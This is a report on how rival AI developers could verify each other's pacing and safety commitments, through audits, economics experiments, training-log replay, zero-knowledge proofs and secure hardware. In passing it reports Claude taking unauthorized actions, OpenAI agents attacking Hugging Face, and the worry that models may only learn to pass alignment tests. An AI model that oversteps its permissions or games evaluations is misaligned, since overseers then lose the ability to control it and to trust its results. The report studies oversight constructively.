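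To check a limit on training compute, an inspector might want to see how many chips a company used, for how long, and with what software. A competitor could learn from the same records how large the next model is, when it will be ready, and which methods made it better. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that companies fear competitors will gain access to the core insights behind their advantage. A developer's refusal to open its records is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because an honest developer has a similar reason to refuse.

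Checking commitments between AI developers is in some respects easier than the comparison with arms control suggests. Two American developers, unlike hostile states, are subject to courts that both trust. They can hire an auditor to examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and tell the rival only whether the company complied, and they can sue the auditor over a leak. A leak would also usually do less damage, since a company that loses a trade secret gives up money or part of its lead, while a state that exposes its defenses may lose a war. This difference is smaller if the companies believe that a lead of a few months could decide the contest.

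Some information is even worth giving to a rival. A developer may well gain if a competitor copies its method for catching rogue agents, since an accident at one company could harm them all. By contrast, a state gains nothing when an enemy learns where its missiles are.

In another respect, companies have a harder time than states, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is very hard, socially and legally, for AI companies to share detailed information in private. Their researchers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to be very useful.

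The severity of the conflict depends on how the check is designed. According to Harack and colleagues, a check that revealed only whether a developer had complied might involve no trade-off, and cryptographic and hardware methods aim to provide such checks. They are still easier to design for a promise to run a test than for a promise about the pace of development.

### Limits on what can be counted

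Negotiators can also replace the promise they want with one that is easier to measure. People worry about a model's dangerous capability, but that is hard to define and harder to forecast, so the usual substitute is training compute. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware the easiest of AI's main ingredients to govern, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and people are hard to monitor.

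A compute limit becomes a worse substitute for a capability limit over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. Two years after rivals agree on a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that obeys it can build a model that would once have taken 4 × 10²⁶. To hold capability at the original level, the rivals would have to cut the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁵. The 5,000 unexplained chips in the earlier example could exceed that lower limit in under five months, compared with 19 months for the original. Efficiency gains therefore loosen a fixed limit, and they make a falling limit harder to verify because smaller gaps in a developer's declaration could hide a violation.

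Developers can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem, which a limit on training does not cover. Baker and colleagues accept the general point that even if inspectors can prove a company trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, someone must still work out whether that limit achieves the policy's purpose.

A fixed waiting period, by contrast, adds proportionally more time as development speeds up. If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, a wait of 14 days adds about 8 percent to the cycle. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, the same wait adds 23 percent. Both figures overstate the delay because they assume that the company makes no progress during the wait, when in fact its staff and older models keep working. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic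 is willing to pace the frontier*, grants this assumption for the sake of argument and supposes that six more generations separate current models from ones that Anthropic could no longer stop. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait would then delay that point by 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

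### The slower training of summer 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had held back reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. Their statements show how much a rival would need to know before relying on a developer's claim that it had slowed down.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company did not name all the models, give the dates of the pause, or publish its previous schedule.

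Anthropic wrote that it had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks for the model to practice on) for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had since resumed. The company did not report what share had stopped. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), it said it had used the time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) described the same step as a pause in training unreleased models. A competitor who read only Nolan's account might think Anthropic had stopped all training, but Anthropic's own wording would be true even if most training had continued.

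Good evidence of such a pause would be easy to find inside either company. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and their systems record which job ran on which chips. A two-week gap in the saved copies of every model on an agreed list, together with logs of what the chips did instead, would convince most skeptics. Little of this is visible from outside. OpenAI's smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the slowdown, so its data centers may have looked as busy as ever.

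Even with all these records, a rival would need to know what the developer would have done without the pause. Suppose a developer plans to train a model for 12 weeks on 50,000 chips. It pauses for two weeks and then uses 60,000 chips for the remaining ten. The model gets the same total amount of computing and is ready on the same day. The developer could truthfully say that it paused, even though the pause delayed nothing. Whether anything like this happened in 2026 is unknown. Astra's release within weeks of OpenAI's announcement does not settle the matter, because OpenAI might have released it even earlier without the pause.

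"Slower" could mean slower than the company's earlier plan, its previous model, or its competitors. Comparing with the plan is probably the most useful way to judge restraint, but it works only if someone outside the company received the plan in advance. An advance copy matters most for a run that has not begun, like the one OpenAI put on hold, because such a run leaves no training records.

The same difficulty affects the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If an embedded evaluator had seen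 the November date in a plan from the summer, a rival could treat the delay as a real sacrifice. Otherwise the rival has to take Anthropic's word for both dates.

Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, meaning decisions that put safety before speed, from pacing across the industry, which it said should be "legible and verifiable". It did not present its August measures as something for competitors to rely on. The tools for pacing across the industry are mostly missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

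### Whether there is anything precise enough to verify

Cotra doubts that verification should come first. She thinks AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a company reports good scores on an alignment test, outsiders can hardly tell whether its models are safe or have only learned to do well on such tests.

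Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence before anyone tries to audit conclusions, and to publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then test each other's methods. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but profit less from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones without being noticed. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out to protect trade secrets. In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, she and her colleagues described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code.

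One reply is that companies can make their claims precise if they choose to. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), Amodo urges research teams to design verification systems around specific claims. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how a developer might rewrite some familiar statements.

| Usual statement | Testable version |
|---|---|
| We slowed our training. | From 4 to 18 August, no job changed any model on list A, and total training compute for the quarter stayed below the figure in the plan we gave our evaluator on 1 July. |
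| We wait before using new models in research. | For 14 days after the last training step, only the accounts on list B can use the model, and our evaluator can read every request. |
| Our monitoring is adequate. | Our monitors cover every run in which a model can use tools, and catch at least 90 percent of the violations that an outside team plants. |

The first two rewritten claims are about conduct, and an evaluator with access to the logs could confirm or refute them within days. Cotra's objection still holds for the third. A monitor that catches nine in ten planted violations might miss the one kind that nobody thought to plant, so people would still argue about whether the monitoring was adequate even if the figure were verified. Developers can therefore make checkable promises about their conduct long before anyone can verify how safe their models are. Starting with conduct is somewhat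 risky, because a company that chooses its own wording will tend to promise whatever it was going to do anyway.

### Promises that depend on what a rival does

Some commitments depend on what other developers do, so a company has to observe its rivals to know what its own commitment requires. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic could read such an agreement, but it would also need a way to check that development was not continuing at any of the other companies, which would be in several countries.

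Other clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. In August 2026, it said it would revise the framework.

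Half of that condition is easy to observe, because a release is public. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to decide that they are not. If two developers had the same clause, one could misjudge the other's safeguards and relax its own, which would give the other valid grounds to do the same. Public acknowledgment would at least show each developer that the other had acted. It would be safer for an outside auditor with access to both companies to decide whether the condition had been met.

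## Experiments with people: promises, noisy monitoring, informers and auditors' pay

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a two-player game to study how competitors trade safety for speed when a rival may do the same. They analyzed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online. Each player acted as a company in a technology race and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid a little more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

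A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules made a little cheating very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 units, while two who never choose it can each expect about 7. But a player who makes a single unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, and can expect 99 units.

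After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence their choices, but neither prediction held. The rival's last move mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe choice as after a safe one, though a second statistical method found a weaker link that narrowly missed significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often if both players had just played safe, but among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead tended to repeat it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after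 their predictions had failed.

The race had perfect monitoring, since both players could see every choice the other made, but more than half of the choices were still unsafe. The players had no way to make an agreement that the monitoring could support. The experiment had no version with hidden choices, so it cannot show whether seeing the rival's moves made players more or less careful.

### Promises

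People cooperate much more when they can talk before or during such a game, even where, according to game theory, they have no reason to believe each other. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 experimental results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk was more cooperative than 84 percent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which are closer to AI companies' published commitments.

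Talk helped cooperation more in larger groups. That is encouraging for an agreement among five or six companies, because cooperation otherwise tends to fall as a group grows. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found such a fall even when they held the main payoffs from cooperating and cheating constant. They attribute it to greater uncertainty about what the other players will do, which discussion might reduce.

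Promises may explain only a small part of why talking increases cooperation. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74 percent of the increase to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting on that judgment. That leaves about 15 points for everything else, including promises. Altman and Amodei may be good judges of each other, but each answers to a board and to investors, and the board could replace him.

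The effect of communication also depends on who is talking. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, ran a field experiment in small communities and found that discussion helped mainly people who were not already socially close. The implication for Altman and Musk, who founded OpenAI together before Musk sued it, is unclear. In Camera, Casari and Bigoni's *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some kinds of statement did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action, so a firmer promise is not always more effective.

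The main reason for caution about all these results is that the stakes are so small. A participant who keeps a promise out of decency usually gives up a few pounds of their own, while a chief executive may give up billions that belong to other people, and company lawyers will already have checked the promise for exceptions. Laboratory experiments can't offer prizes on that scale, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain at higher stakes.

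### Responding to noisy signals

In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed a player's intended move. A partner who saw a defection could not be sure it was deliberate. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raised the same difficulty because an outsider could see the harm but not whether anyone at OpenAI had intended it.

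Participants cooperated substantially more in the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, meaning that players could sustain it out of self-interest. The successful strategies in those versions were lenient, meaning that players did not retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

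Leniency can help when monitoring is imperfect. For example, the observer described earlier catches nine in ten breaches but raises a false alarm in one in ten quarters without a breach. The table gives the average number of quarters before a rival relying on this observer retaliates under two rules.

| The observed developer | Retaliate after any alarm | Retaliate after two alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|
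| Never cheats | 10 | 110 |
| Cheats every quarter | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Cheats every other quarter | 1.2 | 20 |

Waiting for a second alarm lets an honest agreement last 11 times as long and gives a developer that cheats constantly only about one extra quarter. But a developer that knew the rule could cheat every other quarter for five years on average. Counting alarms over a whole year would make this easier to catch. Leniency is also riskier in a close race between AI developers than in the laboratory, because one extra quarter of secret training might give the cheat a lasting lead.

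### Rewards for informers

A rival could wait for better evidence if someone who knew about a breach would report it. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested how to encourage such reports among price-fixers. Participants played firms in anonymous pairs and set prices from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but a firm that secretly undercut its partner by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. The two could form a cartel by discussing prices beforehand, but they didn't have to charge the price they agreed.

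One group played without any law against cartels. In the other three, an authority sometimes discovered a cartel by chance and fined both members, and either member could report the cartel at any time, before or after the other saw its price. The three groups differed in how the authority treated an informer:

- With fines alone, participants formed fewer cartels, but the surviving cartels charged more, and average prices were higher than with no law at all.
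- With leniency for the first member to report, participants formed fewer cartels still. Prices were lower than with fines alone, though no lower than with no law.
- With a reward for the informer, paid out of the other member's fine, average prices fell to the competitive level.

Under fines alone, cartels could keep prices high because members used reports as a punishment. A member whose partner had undercut it would report the cartel, accepting a fine itself to make the partner pay one too. This is bad for competition policy but could help a safety agreement, whose members want it to last. If a developer could report a cheating rival to an authority with the power to fine, it could punish a breach without resuming the race.

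Rewards, by contrast, broke cartels up. They are therefore a better model for dealing with people inside one company who are hiding a breach together. Bigoni and colleagues think their findings may also apply to corruption and fraud. However, the few cartels that still formed under the reward scheme were mainly attempts to collect the reward by betraying a partner. A large reward for reporting a forbidden training run might likewise tempt an employee to encourage one, or to stay silent until the breach was serious enough to pay well.

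Informing was also simpler in the laboratory, where every report was true and always led to conviction, and the informer was anonymous. An engineer who reports a training run may be wrong about whether it broke a commitment, and may lose their career and valuable shares. A reward would have to cover those losses to have the same effect as in the laboratory.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most direct evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. The regulator could bar a dishonest auditor, and it could close a plant that broke pollution limits or cut off its electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly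 $480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

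1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that such back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

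Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old rules, so they could compare the auditors' reports with another team's findings. In the table, "just under the limit" means a reading between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. The last two rows are about particulates, an air pollutant.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |
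| Audit readings just under the limit (particulates) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just under the limit (particulates) | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still reported far more plants just under the limit than back-checks found.

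Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so differences in the auditors' character cannot explain the result. The experiment was too small to test the four changes separately, but reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. For example, without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still report whatever the plant wanted.

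Actual pollution also fell. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings.

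The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits also did not get more plants to file reports. About three in ten filed none in a typical year under either set of rules.

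The White House Accord resembles the old Gujarat system in that each AI company is to hire its own external auditor. These auditors will not necessarily lie, because a few well-known evaluators of AI models have more reputation to lose than the roughly 40 small firms that worked in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but they add that recent American experience shows it is not enough to keep reports reliable without oversight.

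The six signatories could easily copy the practice of paying auditors from a central fund, and its cost would be trivial beside their spending on computers. Random assignment would achieve less with only two or three qualified evaluators, because each might expect to work for every developer eventually. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments would have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated financial audits. Over several years, an evaluator working among a company's staff may come to share their view of what counts as a breach.

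AI companies also have more ways to resist audits than a textile plant does. Gujarat's industry went to court to end the audit requirement and lost. A frontier developer can also have its lawyers negotiate what a voluntary auditor may see and publish. A common fund for paying auditors would therefore need a standard contract, so that developers who gave up control over auditors' pay could not use the contract terms to influence them instead.

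Back-checks work better for promises about conduct than for claims that safeguards are adequate. A second team could rerun a safety test on a saved copy of a model, or recount the computing jobs in a sample of logs, and compare its result with the auditor's. Even accurate audits may not change a developer's behavior if a bad report has no consequences. In Gujarat the pressure came from the regulator's penalties. The accord has no penalties, so pressure would have to come from customers, governments or rivals that learned what the auditor had found.

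## Technical experiments: proving what was trained or run without revealing it

In Gujarat, a second team could repeat an auditor's pollution readings without learning anything useful to a competing factory. Repeating an audit of an AI developer is more sensitive, because checking how a company trained a model ordinarily requires access to its weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), training data and code. Researchers are building methods that let a company prove facts about its computing without revealing any of these to its rivals.

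Most of these methods start with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. A developer can therefore give a rival the fingerprint of its training log now and show the log to an auditor next year. If the auditor calculates the same fingerprint from the log, the developer has not altered it. The log could still have been false from the start, and the methods differ mainly in how they rule that out.

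### Re-running a random part of the training

A developer trains a model by feeding it data in batches and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Two successive checkpoints, with the data used between them, form a segment of training that someone else can repeat. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed using such records to settle who had trained a model, a method they called proof-of-learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted it to show which data a developer had used. With a refinement from later work, the check has four steps:

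1. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains its checkpoints, its data in order of use, its code and the settings of its random number generators.
2. It hands over fingerprints of the transcript before anyone knows which parts the verifier will examine.
3. The verifier picks segments at random.
4. For each segment, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

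*OVIG* (2026) applies this order of events to cases where a company hires a provider to train its model. The provider gets paid only if every sampled segment passes.

Random selection lets the verifier check relatively few segments. If forbidden work fills 1 percent of the logged segments, each pick has a 99 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 300 picks all miss is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one forbidden segment.

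| Share of segments with forbidden work | 30 re-run | 300 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The length of the log hardly affects the chance of detection. Re-running 300 segments is almost as likely to catch forbidden work in a log of a million segments (0.03 percent of the log) as in a log of 10,000 (3 percent). Deterrence may require re-running far fewer segments. In the earlier worked example, a 14 percent chance of detection per quarter was enough to deter a patient developer. If forbidden work filled 1 percent of the log, re-running 15 segments a quarter would give that chance.

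The arithmetic holds only if the log is complete, which depends on the developer declaring all its chips and sites, and if re-running a segment reproduces the original result closely enough. AI chips introduce tiny random differences into long calculations, so repeating a run does not produce exactly the same weights, and the verifier has to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance is so strict that one accurately reported segment in a thousand fails, an honest developer has a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Repeating each failed segment would remove most of these false alarms if the failures are random.

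Choi and colleagues also wanted a test that took little enough computation to use on every segment. They found that a language model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on. Each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting text from the segment before it, and this advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can look for the effect in a small sample of the data from every segment. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 124 million weights. With a 1 percent sample, the new tests would add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. A verifier could use them to show that a developer had skipped data it claimed to have used, but not to find data missing from the transcript, because the verifier would not know what to look for. Some re-running was therefore still necessary.

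Other researchers had shown that some early proofs could be forged. Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch all the forgeries published by then, but they call the work an opening proposal and offer no mathematical guarantee. Their verifier also sees the data, weights and code, so the developer has to trust it to keep them secret.

The safeguard against forged transcripts requires the developer to fix its dataset in advance. This is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. This limit matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023, and it applies to the stage of training that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had held back in August 2026.

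The transcripts were meant to fit into a wider plan for monitoring large training runs that one of the three authors had recently proposed. Under this plan, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records explaining each snapshot, and inspectors would track chips from the factory so that nobody could collect thousands of them unnoticed.

By September 2026, researchers had applied the method to larger models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that logs every step of a training run and replays about 1 percent of the steps at random while the run continues. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19 percent and raised memory use by at most 11 percent. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, a developer that hides 300 forbidden steps in a run has a 95 percent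 chance of being caught. In tests where the researchers added, removed or swapped data, the system caught nearly every change large enough to have much effect on the model, and the measured detection rates closely matched the theory.

The replays run on the developer's own computers, so a rival never needs to see the training method. But a small program on those computers signs the log, and the rival must trust that the developer cannot alter or imitate that program. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code, and they describe its security as an engineering assumption. They designed the system to help scientists trust each other's published results, where a cheat has much less to gain than a frontier developer would. Their largest tests used only two chips.

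### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a developer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. For an AI model, the process is roughly this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and records every intermediate result.
3. Software turns the calculation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every result is right.
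4. The developer answers random challenges about the equations, and its answers make up the proof.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* why a short proof can cover so much work. One common technique checks the total of a long sum in rounds, each of which halves the number of remaining terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. A developer that lied about the total would almost certainly give a wrong answer in one of the rounds.

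Making the proof is the computationally demanding part. AI chips get their speed from rough arithmetic on small numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic, often on very large ones. The developer must also account for every intermediate result. Working layer by layer, one system used a total of about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory to prove a single step of light fine-tuning (adapting a finished model by training a small add-on) for a model with 7 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's replies as thousands of times slower than producing the replies.

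In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Inference is the running of a finished model, and FlashProve proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

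| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Cost per chip compared with simply running the model | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Preparing the model's fingerprint | about 39 minutes, once per model |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | about 19 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

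For comparison, Xia and colleagues list a time of 803 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. That is about 2.5 tokens a second, though on an older chip.

Proving every reply would be too expensive, at 72 times the normal computing cost, but a developer could prove a random sample instead. It would log a fingerprint of every reply, and a rival's auditor would then pick 300 at random for it to prove. If each request is 1,024 tokens long, one chip would take about 47 minutes to generate the proofs, and the auditor would take about an hour and a half to check them. If the developer had secretly used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of finding out. For this to work, the deployed model would have to compute its replies in exactly the form that the prover can reproduce.

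A proof of this kind could show that the model a company sells is the one that outside evaluators tested. It could also help verify Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research on future models. Anthropic could prove that the logged replies its researchers received during those 14 days came from the older model, but not that nobody had used the new one somewhere else. Anthropic suggests only that such proofs could be one of several tools for verifying compliance with pacing requirements.

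The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs, but it does not have to trust Anthropic or the chip's manufacturer. The team stated and proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Pogorelec explains that the system has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code) and that Anthropic does not promise they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to see whether they express the right guarantee.

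Other methods can tell which model wrote a reply with less computation. *TOPLOC* saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, which a checker can verify by running the model again. It made no errors in its tests, even across different types of chip. However, such fingerprints offer statistical evidence rather than a cryptographic guarantee, and the checker needs access to the model's weights.

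Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving which model it ran. One fine-tuning system in Xia and colleagues' review, tested on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes to prove a step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another takes 17 to 31 seconds, but the review gives no model size for it. If proving each step took a thousand times as long as running it, proving all of a 12-week training run would occupy the same chips for 230 years. Sampling would help here too. If the run had a million steps, proving 300 chosen at random would take about 30 percent as much computing as the run, which is a lot but conceivable.

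*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chooses. It does not prove the training steps, so the computation needed does not grow with the length of the training. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof takes about 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of measurements on separate operations with synthetic data, not timings of a complete audit. The proof also does not show how much computing went into the model. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, legal thresholds for training compute still rely on companies' own reports because no technical method of verifying training exists.

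### Chips that sign a record of their work

Secure chips avoid most of this overhead, but they require the verifier to trust the hardware. In confidential computing, a processor calculates fingerprints of the software and model loaded onto it and signs them with a secret key stored in the chip. A remote verifier compares the signed fingerprints with an approved list. The processor also encrypts its memory so the building's owner cannot read or change what is running. Attestation of this kind could confirm that a company runs its safety monitor alongside a model without revealing either one.

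Some ordinary processors and AI chips already have these features. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. The verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys, which is awkward when the designer is a competitor. For example, Google designs many of its own AI chips, so OpenAI would have to rely on Google's hardware to check Google's compliance.

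Hardware-enabled guarantees would add a separate device that need not come from the chip's maker. In the flexible version, FlexHEG, a small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a device that would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the AI chip, count each operation only once, and record fingerprints of the training data. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would destroy its own secrets, for example by blowing a fuse. Two developers could also require both their digital signatures before a large training run starts. FlexHEG is still a proposal, so a rival has no record of its errors or costs to judge it by.

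Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method, but it might do more to support a promise not to train. When many chips train one model together, they must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a thousand-token reply takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* makes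 the related argument that serving customers naturally divides into separate compartments, while frontier training cannot.

### A neutral computing facility

Someone still has to re-run the sampled segments, and neither developer will send its weights to the other. Both could instead send them to a small computing facility that both trust and that has no connection to the internet. A check there might go as follows:

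1. The developers agree on a test and on the exact program that will run it, and each inspects the program.
2. The developer under examination delivers its encrypted weights and logs.
3. The facility confirms that their fingerprints match the ones the developer handed over earlier.
4. It runs the test, releases the word "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that devices on a data center's network cables capture evidence of what was trained or run, and that separate, isolated facilities evaluate random samples of it. The paper favors this approach over zero-knowledge proofs for now, but supports switching if the proofs become the better choice.

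A rival can uncover a secret through yes-or-no answers if it asks enough questions. Suppose the facility will disclose whether a model's training compute was above any figure the rival names. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the possible range about a thousandfold. The developers therefore need to fix the questions and thresholds in advance, with neither side able to add more after seeing an answer.

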